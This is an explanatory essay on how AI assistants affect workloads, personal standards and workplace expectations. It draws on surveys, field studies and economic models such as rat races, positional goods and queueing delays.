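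Suppose two consultants at the same firm each spend ten hours on a weekly report, and one of them gets an AI assistant that halves the time. The firm then decides that all reports should contain 30 percent more analysis.

| Hours per report | Before | With assistant, old standard | With assistant, higher standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant with the assistant | 10 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Consultant without it | 10 | 10 | 13 |
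| Difference | 0 | 5 | 6.5 |

A researcher who compared the two would conclude that the assistant saves 6.5 hours. In fact its user works only 3.5 hours less than before, and her colleague works three hours more. If the assistant saves a share *s* of the time and the standard multiplies the amount of work by *m*, the difference between them is

10*m* − 10*m*(1 − *s*) = 10*ms*

hours. The higher the shared standard, the more time the assistant appears to save, even though both consultants have more to do. If the firm instead added a weekly review that took each of them an hour, the extra hour would cancel out and the researcher would never see it.

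Comparing each person's hours before and after doesn't solve the problem, because the researcher still subtracts the non-users' change from the users'. Random assignment doesn't solve it either, because it makes the two groups alike at the start but they still have the same manager. The comparison detects a higher standard only to the extent that the standard adds more hours for users than for non-users.

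Standards probably changed little during the Copilot trial, because each firm could buy only 300 licences and the median participant had one close colleague with access. A manager with two Copilot users in a team of eight has little reason to raise everyone's targets. Dillon and colleagues found no significant differences between participants who had more colleagues with access and those who had fewer, but even in the group with more, only 37 percent of close colleagues had access on average. So although the trial is good evidence about the effects of giving a few people an assistant, it is weak evidence about what happens when everybody has one.

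By the summer of 2026, many more workplaces had reached that point. Lazer and colleagues found that 66 percent of workers who said almost everyone at their workplace used AI also said their employer had expected more of them since AI became available, compared with 25 percent where only a few people used it. Demanding employers may also be the keenest to adopt AI, so the difference could partly reflect the kind of employer rather than the use of AI.

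Comparing users with non-users misses any effect AI has on both groups, a problem economists call the "missing intercept". Humlum and Vestergaard test for it in several ways. Non-users at workplaces that encouraged chatbots fared much like non-users elsewhere. In their model of the labour market, adopters affect other workers only if the adopters' own pay or employment changes, and neither did. Almost all non-users also said that AI had made no difference to their earnings.

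These checks make it unlikely that chatbots had changed non-users' pay or employment by the end of 2024. They are less informative about standards, because a manager can start to expect longer reports or faster replies without changing anyone's pay or contracted hours. In the same survey, about 4 percent of non-users said that AI had given them new work, which is a small sign of this kind of effect. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, the figure was 10 percent, and much of their new work was monitoring and responding to pupils' use of AI.

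Jiang and colleagues' method can pick up a rise in expectations across an occupation because it counts everyone in that occupation, whether or not they use AI. If clients came to expect more from all consultants, the extra hours would appear in the diaries. But so would the effects of anything else that happened to consultants in the same year. Higher expectations could therefore explain some of the 3.75-hour increase, but the diaries don't show how much.

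A better test would give assistants to everyone at some randomly chosen firms and to nobody at others. Researchers could then track hours with diaries and ask managers at both kinds of firm how much work they consider enough. If the firms competed for the same clients, even this trial could miss part of the change, because a client who gets a longer report from one firm may start asking the others for one.

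## Do people who delegate to AI raise their own standards?

People who delegate to AI often take on more work without being asked. They may have come to expect more of themselves, or they may only be doing more because each task takes less time. Researchers can't tell which from records of hours worked, so they have to watch people at work and ask them why they do more.

### Extra work that nobody asked for

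Ranganathan and Ye (2026), two researchers at UC Berkeley's business school, studied AI use at an American technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They described their results in the Harvard Business Review article *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*. The company paid for AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them. Employees nevertheless worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more hours of the day, often on their own initiative.

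Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. Many people attempted work they would once have outsourced, postponed or avoided. Some of this shifted work to other people and created more of it. Engineers, for example, had to correct and finish code colleagues had written with AI, often after an informal request in a chat thread or at their desks.

Employees also began working during pauses. They sent prompts at lunch, in meetings or while a file loaded, and some sent a "quick last prompt" before leaving their desks so that the AI could work while they were away. Typing a line to a chatbot felt more like chatting than working. Some realised only later that their breaks no longer refreshed them.

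Many people kept several tasks going at once, writing code by hand while AI wrote another version, or running several agents in parallel. They felt productive, but they had more unfinished tasks to keep track of. One engineer had expected to save time and work less, but told the researchers, "You just work the same amount or even more."

Ranganathan and Ye observed people in person two days a week, followed the company's internal messages and held more than 40 interviews. Ye told Counts, who interviewed her for the university, that she and Ranganathan did not start with a hypothesis about whether AI increases or reduces work. Their method is good for finding out how extra work begins, since an observer can see a designer open a coding tool that nobody asked her to use.

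The study is less useful for measuring how much extra work people did. The article gives no figures for hours. The researchers had no comparison group without AI, so a product deadline or a change in management could also have made people busier. Employees had to remember how they worked before AI, and staff at one technology company may be unusually keen to experiment. Ranganathan and Ye called the research "in-progress" in February 2026, and they don't appear to have published a fuller paper since.

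### Feeling able to do more

Ranganathan and Ye think people did more because AI made it "feel possible, accessible, and in many cases intrinsically rewarding". Psychologists call a person's belief that they can carry out a task *self-efficacy*. Someone who believes they can write code is more likely to try.

Anthropic reported a similar change among its own staff in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers about their use of its assistant, Claude, and interviewed 53 of them. Engineers who normally worked on servers and databases were now building user interfaces. One said they could work on parts of the software they would once have been scared to touch.

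On average, respondents estimated that 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude. They used Claude in about 59 percent of their work, so this extra work made up roughly 16 percent of everything they did. It included interactive dashboards, documentation, tests and experiments that would have taken too long by hand.

The 27 percent is approximate. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind the study, people chose one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of these bands, the result would have been 10 percent even with no extra work. The answers were not anonymous, and keen users may have been more likely to respond. Respondents also had to guess what would have happened without Claude, which is hard for anyone who uses it every day.

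People can come to believe they are able to do more without wanting anything new. Suppose the consultant always wanted charts in her reports but didn't know how to make them. Her assistant can now draw them, but her standard has risen only if she now thinks a report without charts is unfinished. Ye described something closer to a raised standard when she told Counts that people's idea of "my job" had widened. A designer who now feels responsible for working code may no longer be satisfied with a drawing.

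### Getting used to higher output

People's standards may also rise because they get used to their own results. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon argued that people usually stop searching when they find an option that meets their *aspiration level*, rather than looking for the best possible one. This level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Richard Cyert and James March applied this idea to firms in 1963. In their model, a firm sets its next target by combining its last target, its own recent results and the results of similar firms.

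For one person, leaving out comparisons with others, a simple version is

next standard = (1 − *w*) × current standard + *w* × latest result

where *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the latest result. Suppose the consultant's standard is one report a week and *w* is 0.2. She gets an assistant and starts writing two a week, only because each one now takes less time. Her standard rises to 1.2 reports after one week, 1.6 after four and 1.9 after twelve. Her price response has gradually become a preference shift, although nobody has asked her for more.

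If she then loses the assistant and goes back to one report a week, her standard falls to about 1.4 after another four weeks. She is disappointed with herself, but less each week. If she instead works twenty hours a week to keep writing two, her standard doesn't fall.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people judge outcomes as gains or losses compared with a starting point, called the *reference point*, and that a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. Suppose the consultant would give up to four hours of free time for a second report while she sees it as a bonus, but up to eight once going without it feels like a loss. The report takes five hours with the assistant, so at first she doesn't write it. After a busy month gets her used to writing two, she keeps writing the second, although it takes as long as before and the fee is the same.

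There is little direct evidence that AI users' standards change in these ways. Ye told Counts that expectations can "gradually reset" until what was once extra effort becomes standard performance. This is her interpretation of what she saw and heard, and she could mean employees' own expectations, their managers' or both.

Anthropic's later study of its workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), has the same ambiguity. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an article about the study, reports that employees start on harder problems as soon as a new model is available. Their aspirations may have risen, but people would also try harder problems if the new model made them feasible for the first time. One employee described "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible, which suggests that other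 people's expectations matter too.

### Keeping agents busy

An idle agent may feel like a waste, though few people mind an idle washing machine. The "quick last prompt" at the Berkeley researchers' company fits this. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, agents that Anthropic's staff were using interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even so, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents spent 80 percent of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

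Many people outside Anthropic also run several agents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Each week, more than 10 percent of users ran three or more agents at the same time. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

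These figures show that people delegate more, but not that idle agents make them uneasy. Someone may run three agents because they have three things to do. Researchers could test this directly by showing some users a list of their idle agents, hiding it from others, and comparing how much work each group starts.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the company's researchers don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not, because people have to deal with whatever the agents produce. Suppose the consultant needs ten minutes to check each hour of an agent's work. If the agent works for eight hours overnight, she begins the next day with 80 minutes of checking, which is worthwhile only if she has a use for the work.

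### Expecting AI to save more time than it does

People may also take on too much because they overestimate how much time AI will save. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) investigated this in three preregistered studies with 2,691 people. The studies used 24 short tasks, such as adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake and writing a thank-you message.

In the second study, one group of people predicted how long the tasks would take with and without help. The researchers then randomly assigned people in another group to do the tasks alone or with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

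| Average seconds per task | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 97.1 | 41.4 |
| Actual | 93.7 | 86.2 |
| Actual, easier tasks only | 60.2 | 70.2 |

People predicted that AI would cut the time by 58 percent, or 55.7 seconds. It saved 7.5 seconds, or 8 percent, which was not statistically significant. On the easier tasks, people took ten seconds longer with AI.

People predicted their unaided times quite accurately, but greatly underestimated how long the tasks would take with AI. On average, those using AI spent 48.7 seconds on the prompt and 37.6 seconds on the answer. AI also saved them some effort, but less than they expected. People working alone rated their mental effort at 2.36 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.74 for those with AI. So it may be reasonable to use a chatbot to save effort even if it saves no time. But in the other two studies, where people could choose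 whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who didn't.

Using AI did not correct the mistake. In the third study, some people had to use AI for two tasks and others had to work alone. When both groups could choose, those who had used AI chose it for 44.5 percent of the next tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had worked alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. The researchers measured this straight afterwards, so the effect might not last.

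All of the tasks took less than five minutes, so there was little time to save. AI may save a much larger share of the time on a ten-hour report, but people can misjudge longer tasks too. In a 2025 experiment by the research nonprofit METR, which Yu and colleagues cite, AI slowed professional software developers down by 19 percent, though they had expected it to speed them up.

Yu and colleagues didn't ask people how much work they would take on, so their results don't show that anyone's standard rose. Still, a similar mistake could easily lead to overwork. If the consultant expects her assistant to cut the time per report by 58 percent, she can promise two reports and plan to spend 8.4 hours on them. If it saves only 8 percent, they take 18.4 hours. She may end up worse off, even though her preferences haven't changed, because she planned around a saving that mostly doesn't exist.

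### A lower price or a new preference?

The time AI saves could explain most of these findings at least as well as a change in what people want. Anthropic's staff said that some of their extra work would not have been worth the time by hand. Employees in the Berkeley study revived tasks they had long postponed, so presumably they had wanted to do them all along.

AI can also make a task less unpleasant without making it much quicker. One Anthropic employee said they were willing to tackle many more problems because Claude greatly reduced the energy needed to start. Another enjoyed being pickier with Claude than with people. Perhaps this employee had always wanted a fifth revision but felt awkward asking a colleague for it, in which case their standards hadn't risen.

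People who let an agent do more may not expect more of themselves. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 73,093 Reddit posts from January to April 2026 about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer. They found that users kept widening what the agent could do. One user, for example, was working on getting their agent a phone number and a debit card.

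Users often said they had gained freedom from doing the work themselves, rather than better results. Someone who gives an agent a debit card to order groceries has delegated more, but may want the same groceries as before. One user complained that OpenClaw was supposed to give people more time, yet "it feels like time is decreasing by the day". Ma and colleagues based these themes on a close reading of 40 excerpts, so they can't say how common either experience is.

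Some evidence does suggest a change in what people want. One Anthropic engineer had believed they enjoyed writing code, but found that they "actually just enjoy" what they get out of it. Even then, the engineer may have discovered a preference they already had. The people who prompted AI during their breaks may have formed a habit, which is different from a new desire or a higher standard, since a person can do something habitually without wanting to or thinking they should.

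Ye noticed that employees talked about momentum while they were prompting and experimenting. When they stepped back, she told Counts, some felt busier, more stretched or less able to disconnect. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogged about the Harvard Business Review article, likewise found his productivity boost "exhausting". The shift Ye described makes people's own accounts harder to interpret, because a researcher who asked the same person at both moments might conclude first that they wanted the extra work and then that they didn't.

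### Tests that could tell them apart

Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the time a task takes, or by holding it constant, and observing what people choose.

| Test | Result if people are responding to price | Result if their preferences have shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what is good enough before and after they get an assistant | The same answer | A higher standard afterwards |
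| Take the assistant away | They return to their old output without much regret | They work longer to keep up, or feel they are falling short |
| Offer a saved hour as time off, early on and again months later | About as many accept each time | Fewer accept the second time |

People can't easily describe their standards in the abstract, so examples would help. Before the consultant gets her AI assistant, a researcher could give her ten reports of varying quality and ask which she would send to a client. Six months later, the researcher could show her ten similar reports and tell her that improving each one would take as long as it would have without the assistant. If she now rejects reports that she would once have sent, her standard has risen. The researcher should also ask which reports she thinks the client would accept. If only that answer has changed, she is facing a norm shift.

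Taking the assistant away is a stronger test, because people have to act on their standards. A study could give assistants to a random half of a group for six months, remove them, and then compare the two halves for several weeks. A one-day outage would be too short, because most people could put off their work. Without assistants, both halves would need ten hours to write a report. If the former users still tried to write more reports than the others, or felt worse about writing only one, the assistant would probably have changed what they wanted. Their clients would need to know that the assistants were gone, or the former users might only be trying to meet the clients' new expectations.

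An employer who tested people by offering them an hour off would have to pay them for the hour and promise not to think less of anyone who took it. A single offer would show how many people prefer free time to extra work, but not whether AI had changed that preference. Suppose 60 out of 100 people with AI assistants accept at the start and only 40 accept six months later, while the number stays at 60 in a group without assistants. That would suggest a shift towards work. But if the assistants had improved in the meantime, people might choose work because they could get more done in the hour, even if their preference hadn't changed. The researchers could avoid this problem by having people choose between the hour off and the same specific task each time.

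Anthropic, Ranganathan and Ye, Yu and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues ran none of these tests. The Danish and Korean researchers asked workers about saved time, not about what they considered good enough. The Copilot trial had the random assignment that a withdrawal test needs, but Dillon and colleagues used it to measure time and tasks. Yu and colleagues came closest when they randomly assigned some people to use AI and then let them choose whether to use it again, but they recorded that choice rather than how good an answer people wanted.

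### Users who settle for less

Delegation can also lower a person's standards. If people get used to their recent results, they could come to accept passable work when an assistant regularly produces it, just as they could come to expect more when it produces more.

Ma and colleagues found that after repeated failures, OpenClaw users often kept the agent but asked less of it. They changed the underlying model, moved the agent to another host or gave it less ambitious tasks. One user decided to downgrade and wait for the product to improve. These users did not necessarily expect less of themselves, since they could still do the difficult parts by hand. Some went back to checking the agent's work because it could appear to have finished when it hadn't.

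Some people at the company in the Berkeley study seem to have produced more work, but of lower quality. Engineers had to finish incomplete AI-assisted code that colleagues had submitted. A product manager who couldn't write code before may be pleased with a half-working program that frustrates the engineer who has to maintain it. Ranganathan and Ye also warn that the early rise in productivity can give way to lower-quality work, though they report no measurements of quality.

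People may also check less. Hochstein cites an estimate of how long Anthropic's staff would need to read everything their agents produce in a week. The estimate is 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. A week has 168 hours, so the engineers must leave most of their agents' output unread. The finished software may still be good, because automatic tests and other agents can catch errors. But an engineer who used to read every line before approving it now has a different standard for checking.

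A lower standard is sometimes sensible. Engineers in Anthropic's 2025 study gave Claude "throwaway" code and kept difficult design problems for themselves, so they accepted less certainty where mistakes would do little harm. Some were uneasy about how little they now learned, and one said that when output comes so easily, it gets harder to take the time to learn something. Others thought they learned faster, and at least one sometimes worked without Claude to stay sharp.

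Accepting an assistant's answer does not always mean accepting a worse one. Yu and colleagues rejected 4.7 percent of the answers from people working alone as wrong or poor, compared with 2.3 percent from people using AI. The tasks were simple ones that chatbots rarely get wrong.

A person's standards can also rise in one respect and fall in another. The consultant may come to feel that she should write two reports a week, but stop tracing every figure to its source. Whether a researcher concluded that she had become more demanding of herself would depend on whether they counted her reports or checked her figures.

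## When does one person's use of AI raise the bar for everyone?

When one worker does more with AI, managers and clients may start to expect more from her colleagues too. This is most likely when employers compare workers with each other, and when they see the extra work but not the free time spent on it. The resulting competition can leave all the workers worse off, but it can also produce work that other people need.

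### Two colleagues with an afternoon to spare

Suppose Ana and Ben are consultants at the same firm, and an AI assistant saves each of them an afternoon a week. Each can rest or spend the afternoon adding to their reports. The numbers below show how well off they are, counting both free time and standing at work, with Ana's number first.

| | Ben rests | Ben does more |
|---|---|---|
| Ana rests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
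| Ana does more | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ben rests, Ana gets 3 by resting and 4 by doing more. If Ben does more, she gets 1 by resting and 2 by doing more. She is better off doing more whatever Ben does, and the same is true for him. So they both do more and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both rested. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

The numbers follow from two assumptions. A free afternoon is worth 1, and a person who does more than the other gains 2 in standing while the other loses 2. When both do more, the changes in standing cancel out and each has only lost a free afternoon.

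AI can start such a contest by reducing the free time people must give up to do the extra work. Suppose that without the assistant, Ana would have had to give up free time worth 3 to her. She would not do that to gain 2 in standing, and neither would Ben, so both rested. With the assistant, she gives up free time worth only 1. Her decision to do more is then a price response, but Ben faces a norm shift as a result.

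The result changes if the extra work is useful to someone. Suppose Ana and Ben build charts that the other can reuse, and each set is worth 2 to the person who reuses it.

| | Ben rests | Ben does more |
|---|---|---|
| Ana rests | 3, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Ana does more | 4, 3 | 4, 4 |

Both still do more, but now each gets 4 instead of 3, so a rule that made them rest would leave both worse off. Without competition for standing, each would rest and hope the other made the charts, because whoever makes them puts in all the effort. Competition can therefore get people to do useful work that they would otherwise leave to others.

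Often the benefit goes to a client instead. Suppose each consultant's extra work saves the client 3, and the consultants again get 2 each. They would still prefer to agree to rest, since they would gain 2 in total, but the client would lose 6. If the client paid each of them 2 for the extra work, all three would be better off than if both consultants rested.

### Rat races and positional goods

Economists call a contest like the one in the first table a *rat race*. Akerlof (1976), in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race*, describes assembly-line workers who share their line's earnings. Able workers would rather share with other able workers. Nobody can observe ability directly, but everyone can see how fast a line runs. Able workers therefore choose a faster line than they would like, because less able workers can't keep up with it. *Indicator* is Akerlof's term for an easily observed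 characteristic that people use to make predictions. He shows how relying on indicators can distort what people do.

*Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) applied the idea to large law firms. Partners share the firm's income, so they want to promote those associates (junior lawyers) who will keep working hard. They can't see who will, so they look at how many hours each associate bills to clients. Suppose keen associates would ideally work 50 hours a week, and less keen ones would put up with 59 for a chance of becoming partner. A firm that wants only the keen ones has to demand 60, ten hours more than even they would like. The paper found evidence, in data collected from two large firms, that associates did work too many hours.

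If AI let the less keen associates finish a 60-hour workload in 45 hours, the workload would no longer deter them. A firm that still wanted to tell them apart from the keener ones might ask for more work, even if no client needed it.

*Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* (Barlevy and Neal, 2017) gives a more favourable explanation of long hours. It assumes that new associates don't know whether they have the skills to be partners. The more tasks associates do, the more of the talented ones the firm can identify, so a heavy workload works as an audition. Barlevy and Neal found that experienced lawyers who leave private firms or the partnership track cut their hours significantly, although their hourly pay often rises. This fits their model, since these lawyers no longer need to show that they could be partners. But lawyers leaving a rat race might also cut their hours.

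In a model by Bengt Holmström, young workers put in extra effort so that their output will make them look talented. Employers know this and allow for it, but a worker who stopped would look less talented than she is. The same could happen with AI. If a manager assumes that everyone has an assistant's help with their reports, Ana has to use one too just to avoid being underrated.

Competition of this kind depends on people caring more about their rank in some things than in others. Frank (2005) illustrates this with two choices in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*. Most people say they would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most also say they would rather have four weeks' holiday where others have six than two weeks where others have one.

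Frank calls housing a *positional good* because how people value it depends strongly on what others have. He calls holiday time nonpositional. Because of this difference, people spend too much on houses and take too little leisure. If they minded falling behind in leisure just as much, the two pressures would cancel and there would be no race. At work, a manager can compare Ana's report with Ben's but rarely sees what either of them does with a free afternoon.

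Frank credits both terms to the economist Fred Hirsch. In "The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity", a chapter of his 1976 book, Hirsch argued that economic growth can't satisfy everyone's wish for distinction or a leadership position. A 1977 review in The Harvard Crimson compared the problem to a circus where one man stands on tiptoe to see better, until the whole crowd is on tiptoe.

Hirsch used education as one example. As more people went to college, employers began to require degrees for jobs that had once needed only a high school diploma. *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (Lee, 2016) objects that Hirsch's definition of a positional good is far too broad. A degree may help someone beat other applicants, but they can also learn something while earning it. Similarly, a longer report may help someone outdo a colleague, but it may also be a better report.

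### How employers are setting expectations

Some employers have made AI use part of the job. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo that using AI was now a baseline expectation. Shopify would ask about AI use in performance reviews, and teams that wanted to hire would have to show why AI could not do the work.

By late 2026 many managers said they took AI into account when they judged staff. *AI has cut daily working time* (Ingham, 2026) describes a survey of 1,701 business leaders in seven countries that Nielsen carried out for monday.com, which sells work management software. Of the 350 British leaders, 87 percent said effective prompting had become a key part of appraisals, 83 percent said speed of output had become more important, and 43 percent said AI had shortened their own working day.

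The best-known figures from workers come from a poll commissioned by Hubstaff, which sells software for tracking employees' time. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) reports that the polling firm Pollfish surveyed 1,068 full-time American workers with computer-based jobs in October. Of those who used AI, 46 percent said they were expected to handle more work after they started using it, and 5 percent said they were expected to handle less.

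When asked what they did with the time AI saved, 39 percent said they finished work earlier, 26 percent said they did additional tasks, and 15 percent said little had changed. Those who finished earlier may not all have gained free time, because some may have meant that they finished one task earlier and then started another.

Hubstaff did not weight the answers to match the workforce, and its poll can't show that AI caused the higher expectations, since someone promoted in the same year might also have more to handle. In an earlier survey reported by Fortune (2024), 21 percent of workers said their employer had asked them to do more directly because of AI. The two surveys used such different questions that they can't show that pressure had more than doubled by 2026, but Hubstaff's figure is consistent with the Northeastern survey, in which workers were more likely to report higher expectations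 where almost everyone used AI.

*The Fast and Spurious* (Afroz, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 415 software practitioners about AI and their productivity. One described "a growing expectation to deliver more simply because these tools are available", and added that some nontechnical colleagues thought AI could solve everything. Among frequent users, 69 percent found their workload manageable, compared with 55 percent of people who used AI less. About two-thirds of the frequent users felt exhausted, a similar share to the others. The comments about expectations came from an optional question at the end, so they don't show how common the pressure is.

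Workers may also raise expectations by exaggerating. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that people feel pressure to use AI even when it slows them down, and that some lie about how much it has helped. Suppose AI saves Ben and Ana one hour a week each, but Ben tells their manager it saves him five. If the manager then gives everyone five hours of extra work, Ben and Ana each have to find another four hours.

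### More work for readers and reviewers

AI can make a document much quicker to write without making it quicker to read. In the Hubstaff poll, 53 percent of AI users said that at least once a month they received AI-assisted work from colleagues that needed substantial correction, and 45 percent said they spent an hour or more each week reviewing or fixing such work. Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University use the term *workslop* for AI output that looks finished but leaves the real work to its recipient. In their 2025 survey of 1,150 American workers, 40 percent said they had received workslop in the past month, and each case took an average of nearly two hours to deal with. Both surveys rely on recipients' judgement of what AI had produced.

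Afroz and colleagues found a similar shift in software. Frequent users were more likely than other developers to say they wrote more code, but 84 percent of them said AI had not reduced the time they spent reviewing code. One developer resented spending longer reading a colleague's document than the colleague had spent writing it. Ana's afternoon of extra work may therefore take Ben an afternoon to read, even if he never tries to match it.

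Even when AI reduces the average time people spend on a task, it can lengthen the wait for everyone. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, explain this with a mathematical model of a team that deals with tasks in the order they arrive. If the team can provide one hour of attention per hour, the average wait before it starts on a task is

*W* = *λ* × *q* / (2 × (1 − *λm*))

Here *λ* is the number of tasks that arrive per hour, *m* is the average time each one takes, and *q* is the average of the squared times. Squaring gives long tasks extra weight, which reflects the fact that one very long task delays every task behind it.

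In Bartolucci and Vivo's illustration, a task takes about an hour by hand. With AI, someone spends half an hour checking a draft. In 15 percent of cases an error gets through, and fixing it later takes an average of 2 hours 20 minutes. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, but the times vary much more.

| Tasks arriving per hour | Average wait, all by hand | Average wait, all with AI |
|---|---|---|
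| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.8 | 2 hours 12 minutes | 2 hours 2 minutes |
| 0.9 | 4 hours 57 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |

AI lengthens the wait when the team has time to spare and shortens it when the team is almost overloaded. The effect reverses when about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour. This comparison assumes that AI doesn't change how many tasks arrive. If faster drafting also raises the arrival rate from 0.5 to 0.8 tasks per hour, the wait goes from 33 minutes to about two hours.

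Busy reviewers may also check less carefully. In the model, a reviewer estimates the chance that each draft contains an error and skips checking those that seem safe enough. Time spent on one draft delays all the others, so the longer the queue, the more risk it makes sense for her to accept. In one example, when risky drafts become more common, she goes from skipping drafts with less than an 11 percent chance of error to skipping those with less than 33 percent. These numbers are illustrative, not measured in a real workplace, but any team can check whether AI reduces its total workload. It does so only if checking drafts and fixing missed errors takes less time than doing the work by hand.

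### When everyone can write a good letter

Employers read job applications partly to learn about the people who wrote them. Suppose a suitable applicant needs one hour to write a letter tailored to the job, and an unsuitable one needs four because they have to look everything up. If the chance of an interview is worth two hours' effort, only the suitable applicant writes one. The letter is a useful signal of suitability, even if the employer doesn't care about letters. Once AI lets either applicant write one in five minutes, both do, and the employer can't tell them apart from their letters.

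*Making Talk Cheap* (2025), by Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, examines applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people apply for short jobs. Employers were willing to pay noticeably more for workers who sent tailored applications before large language models, but not afterwards. Using a model of the market, Galdin and Silbert estimate that if written applications revealed nothing about ability, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

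In *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye report that access to the same website's tool for drafting cover letters made letters more tailored and brought applicants more replies from employers. After the website introduced the tool, however, the link between a tailored letter and a reply became about half as strong. Employers seemed to rely more on workers' past jobs on the site, which is hard on newcomers, who have none. The tool also meant that a good letter helped applicants less, including those who wrote their own.

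A capable engineer who writes poorly in English may give employers a truer impression of her ability with an AI assistant's help. But if every applicant has the same help, each may have to send more applications to get an interview, and recruiters then have to read more cover letters and learn less from each.

Managers now have a similar difficulty with their own staff. AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026) reports that managers in Singapore struggle to tell whose thinking is behind the work they judge. In the monday.com survey, 53 percent of British leaders agreed that AI had made employees' original contributions harder to evaluate. If a well-written report no longer sets Ana apart, she may try to stand out in ways that AI can't easily copy, such as presenting her findings in person. She may also write more reports, work longer hours and reply faster, because her manager can still measure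 those things.

### Are people expecting faster replies?

AI could raise expectations of how available people should be, as mobile email did for some professionals. If Ana's AI assistant drafts an answer to every client within a minute and she only has to approve it, her clients may wonder why Ben takes a day to reply.

There is very little evidence on whether one person's use of AI raises expectations for everyone. Hubstaff reports that AI-generated drafts halved its customer support team's response time, but it gives no figures for how fast customers expected an answer before or after. Afroz and colleagues found that more than 70 percent of developers who often used AI saw no change in the time they spent answering email. People in the Copilot trial did not reply significantly faster. This evidence doesn't rule out a change in expectations. The developers, for example, were describing their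 own time, not what others wanted from them.

Researchers could find out by asking the same people every few months how soon they expect a reply to an ordinary message and how soon they think others expect one from them.

### Agreed limits and shorter weeks

Ana and Ben would both gain from an agreement to rest if each could trust the other to keep it. *Robert Frank (2008) on Positional Externalities* (2015), an outline of Frank's later work, compares such agreements with arms control, in which rival countries can all benefit if they all buy fewer weapons. If Ana and Ben expect to work together for years, they may manage with an informal agreement, because either can go back to doing more if the other breaks it. This is much harder among 200 employees, who can't all watch one another.

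Whoever receives the work can sometimes set a limit instead. In September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health began limiting each lead researcher to six grant applications a year, after AI tools had helped some researchers submit very large numbers. A client could similarly ask every consultant for no more than ten pages. Such limits protect the reader's time and do not require competitors to trust each other. However, they do not guarantee anyone a shorter working week, since a researcher can spend longer on each application.

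Workers can also bargain for time directly. In 2018 the German union IG Metall won many metalworkers the right to work 28 hours a week for up to two years, at lower pay, and then return to full-time hours. An individual who asks for shorter hours may look uncommitted, but a right negotiated for everyone makes the request more ordinary. Bargaining may matter even more with AI, since in the American diary study, hours rose most where workers had little bargaining power.

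Many people in demanding jobs say they would give up money to have less required of them. Above the Law's *A Question for Biglaw Associates* (2007) describes a survey of law firm associates in which 84 percent of 2,377 respondents were willing to take lower pay for a lower billable-hour target. The most popular choice was a 20 percent cut in hours. More recently, Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours* reported that over half of "Gen-Z" associates in another survey would trade some salary for fewer billable hours. Overworked lawyers may have been the most likely to respond, and it is easier to accept a pay cut in a survey than in real life.

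A four-day week turns saved time into a day off before more work can fill it. The largest study so far, published by Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues in 2025, followed 2,896 employees in six countries, at 141 organisations that cut working hours without cutting pay. After six months, employees reported less burnout and more job satisfaction, while staff at 12 companies that kept their usual hours did not show the same improvement. But the organisations had volunteered, and the trials tested shorter weeks rather than AI. Evidence linking AI to shorter weeks is mostly anecdotal. For example, the software company Convictional gave its small staff Fridays off at full pay in 2025, and its chief executive credited AI with making this possible. A proper test would give AI to two groups of firms and shorten the week in only one.

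The main objection to such limits is that they reduce output and help competitors. In ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*, Carl Leonard, a former chairman of the law firm Morrison & Foerster, responded to the associates' survey by saying that fewer hours would not work for a firm that wants to be very successful. He doubted that lawyers who want to work less would accept being "so so" lawyers in return.

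His point about competition is strongest when one firm acts alone. If Ana and Ben's firm limits its reports to ten pages and a rival offers thirty, clients may leave. A limit on every firm in the market prevents this, unless clients can go to firms abroad. How much output is lost under a limit also depends on what people would have done with the time. If Ana's extra pages only offset Ben's, the client loses little without them, and the firm saves the time someone would have spent reviewing them.

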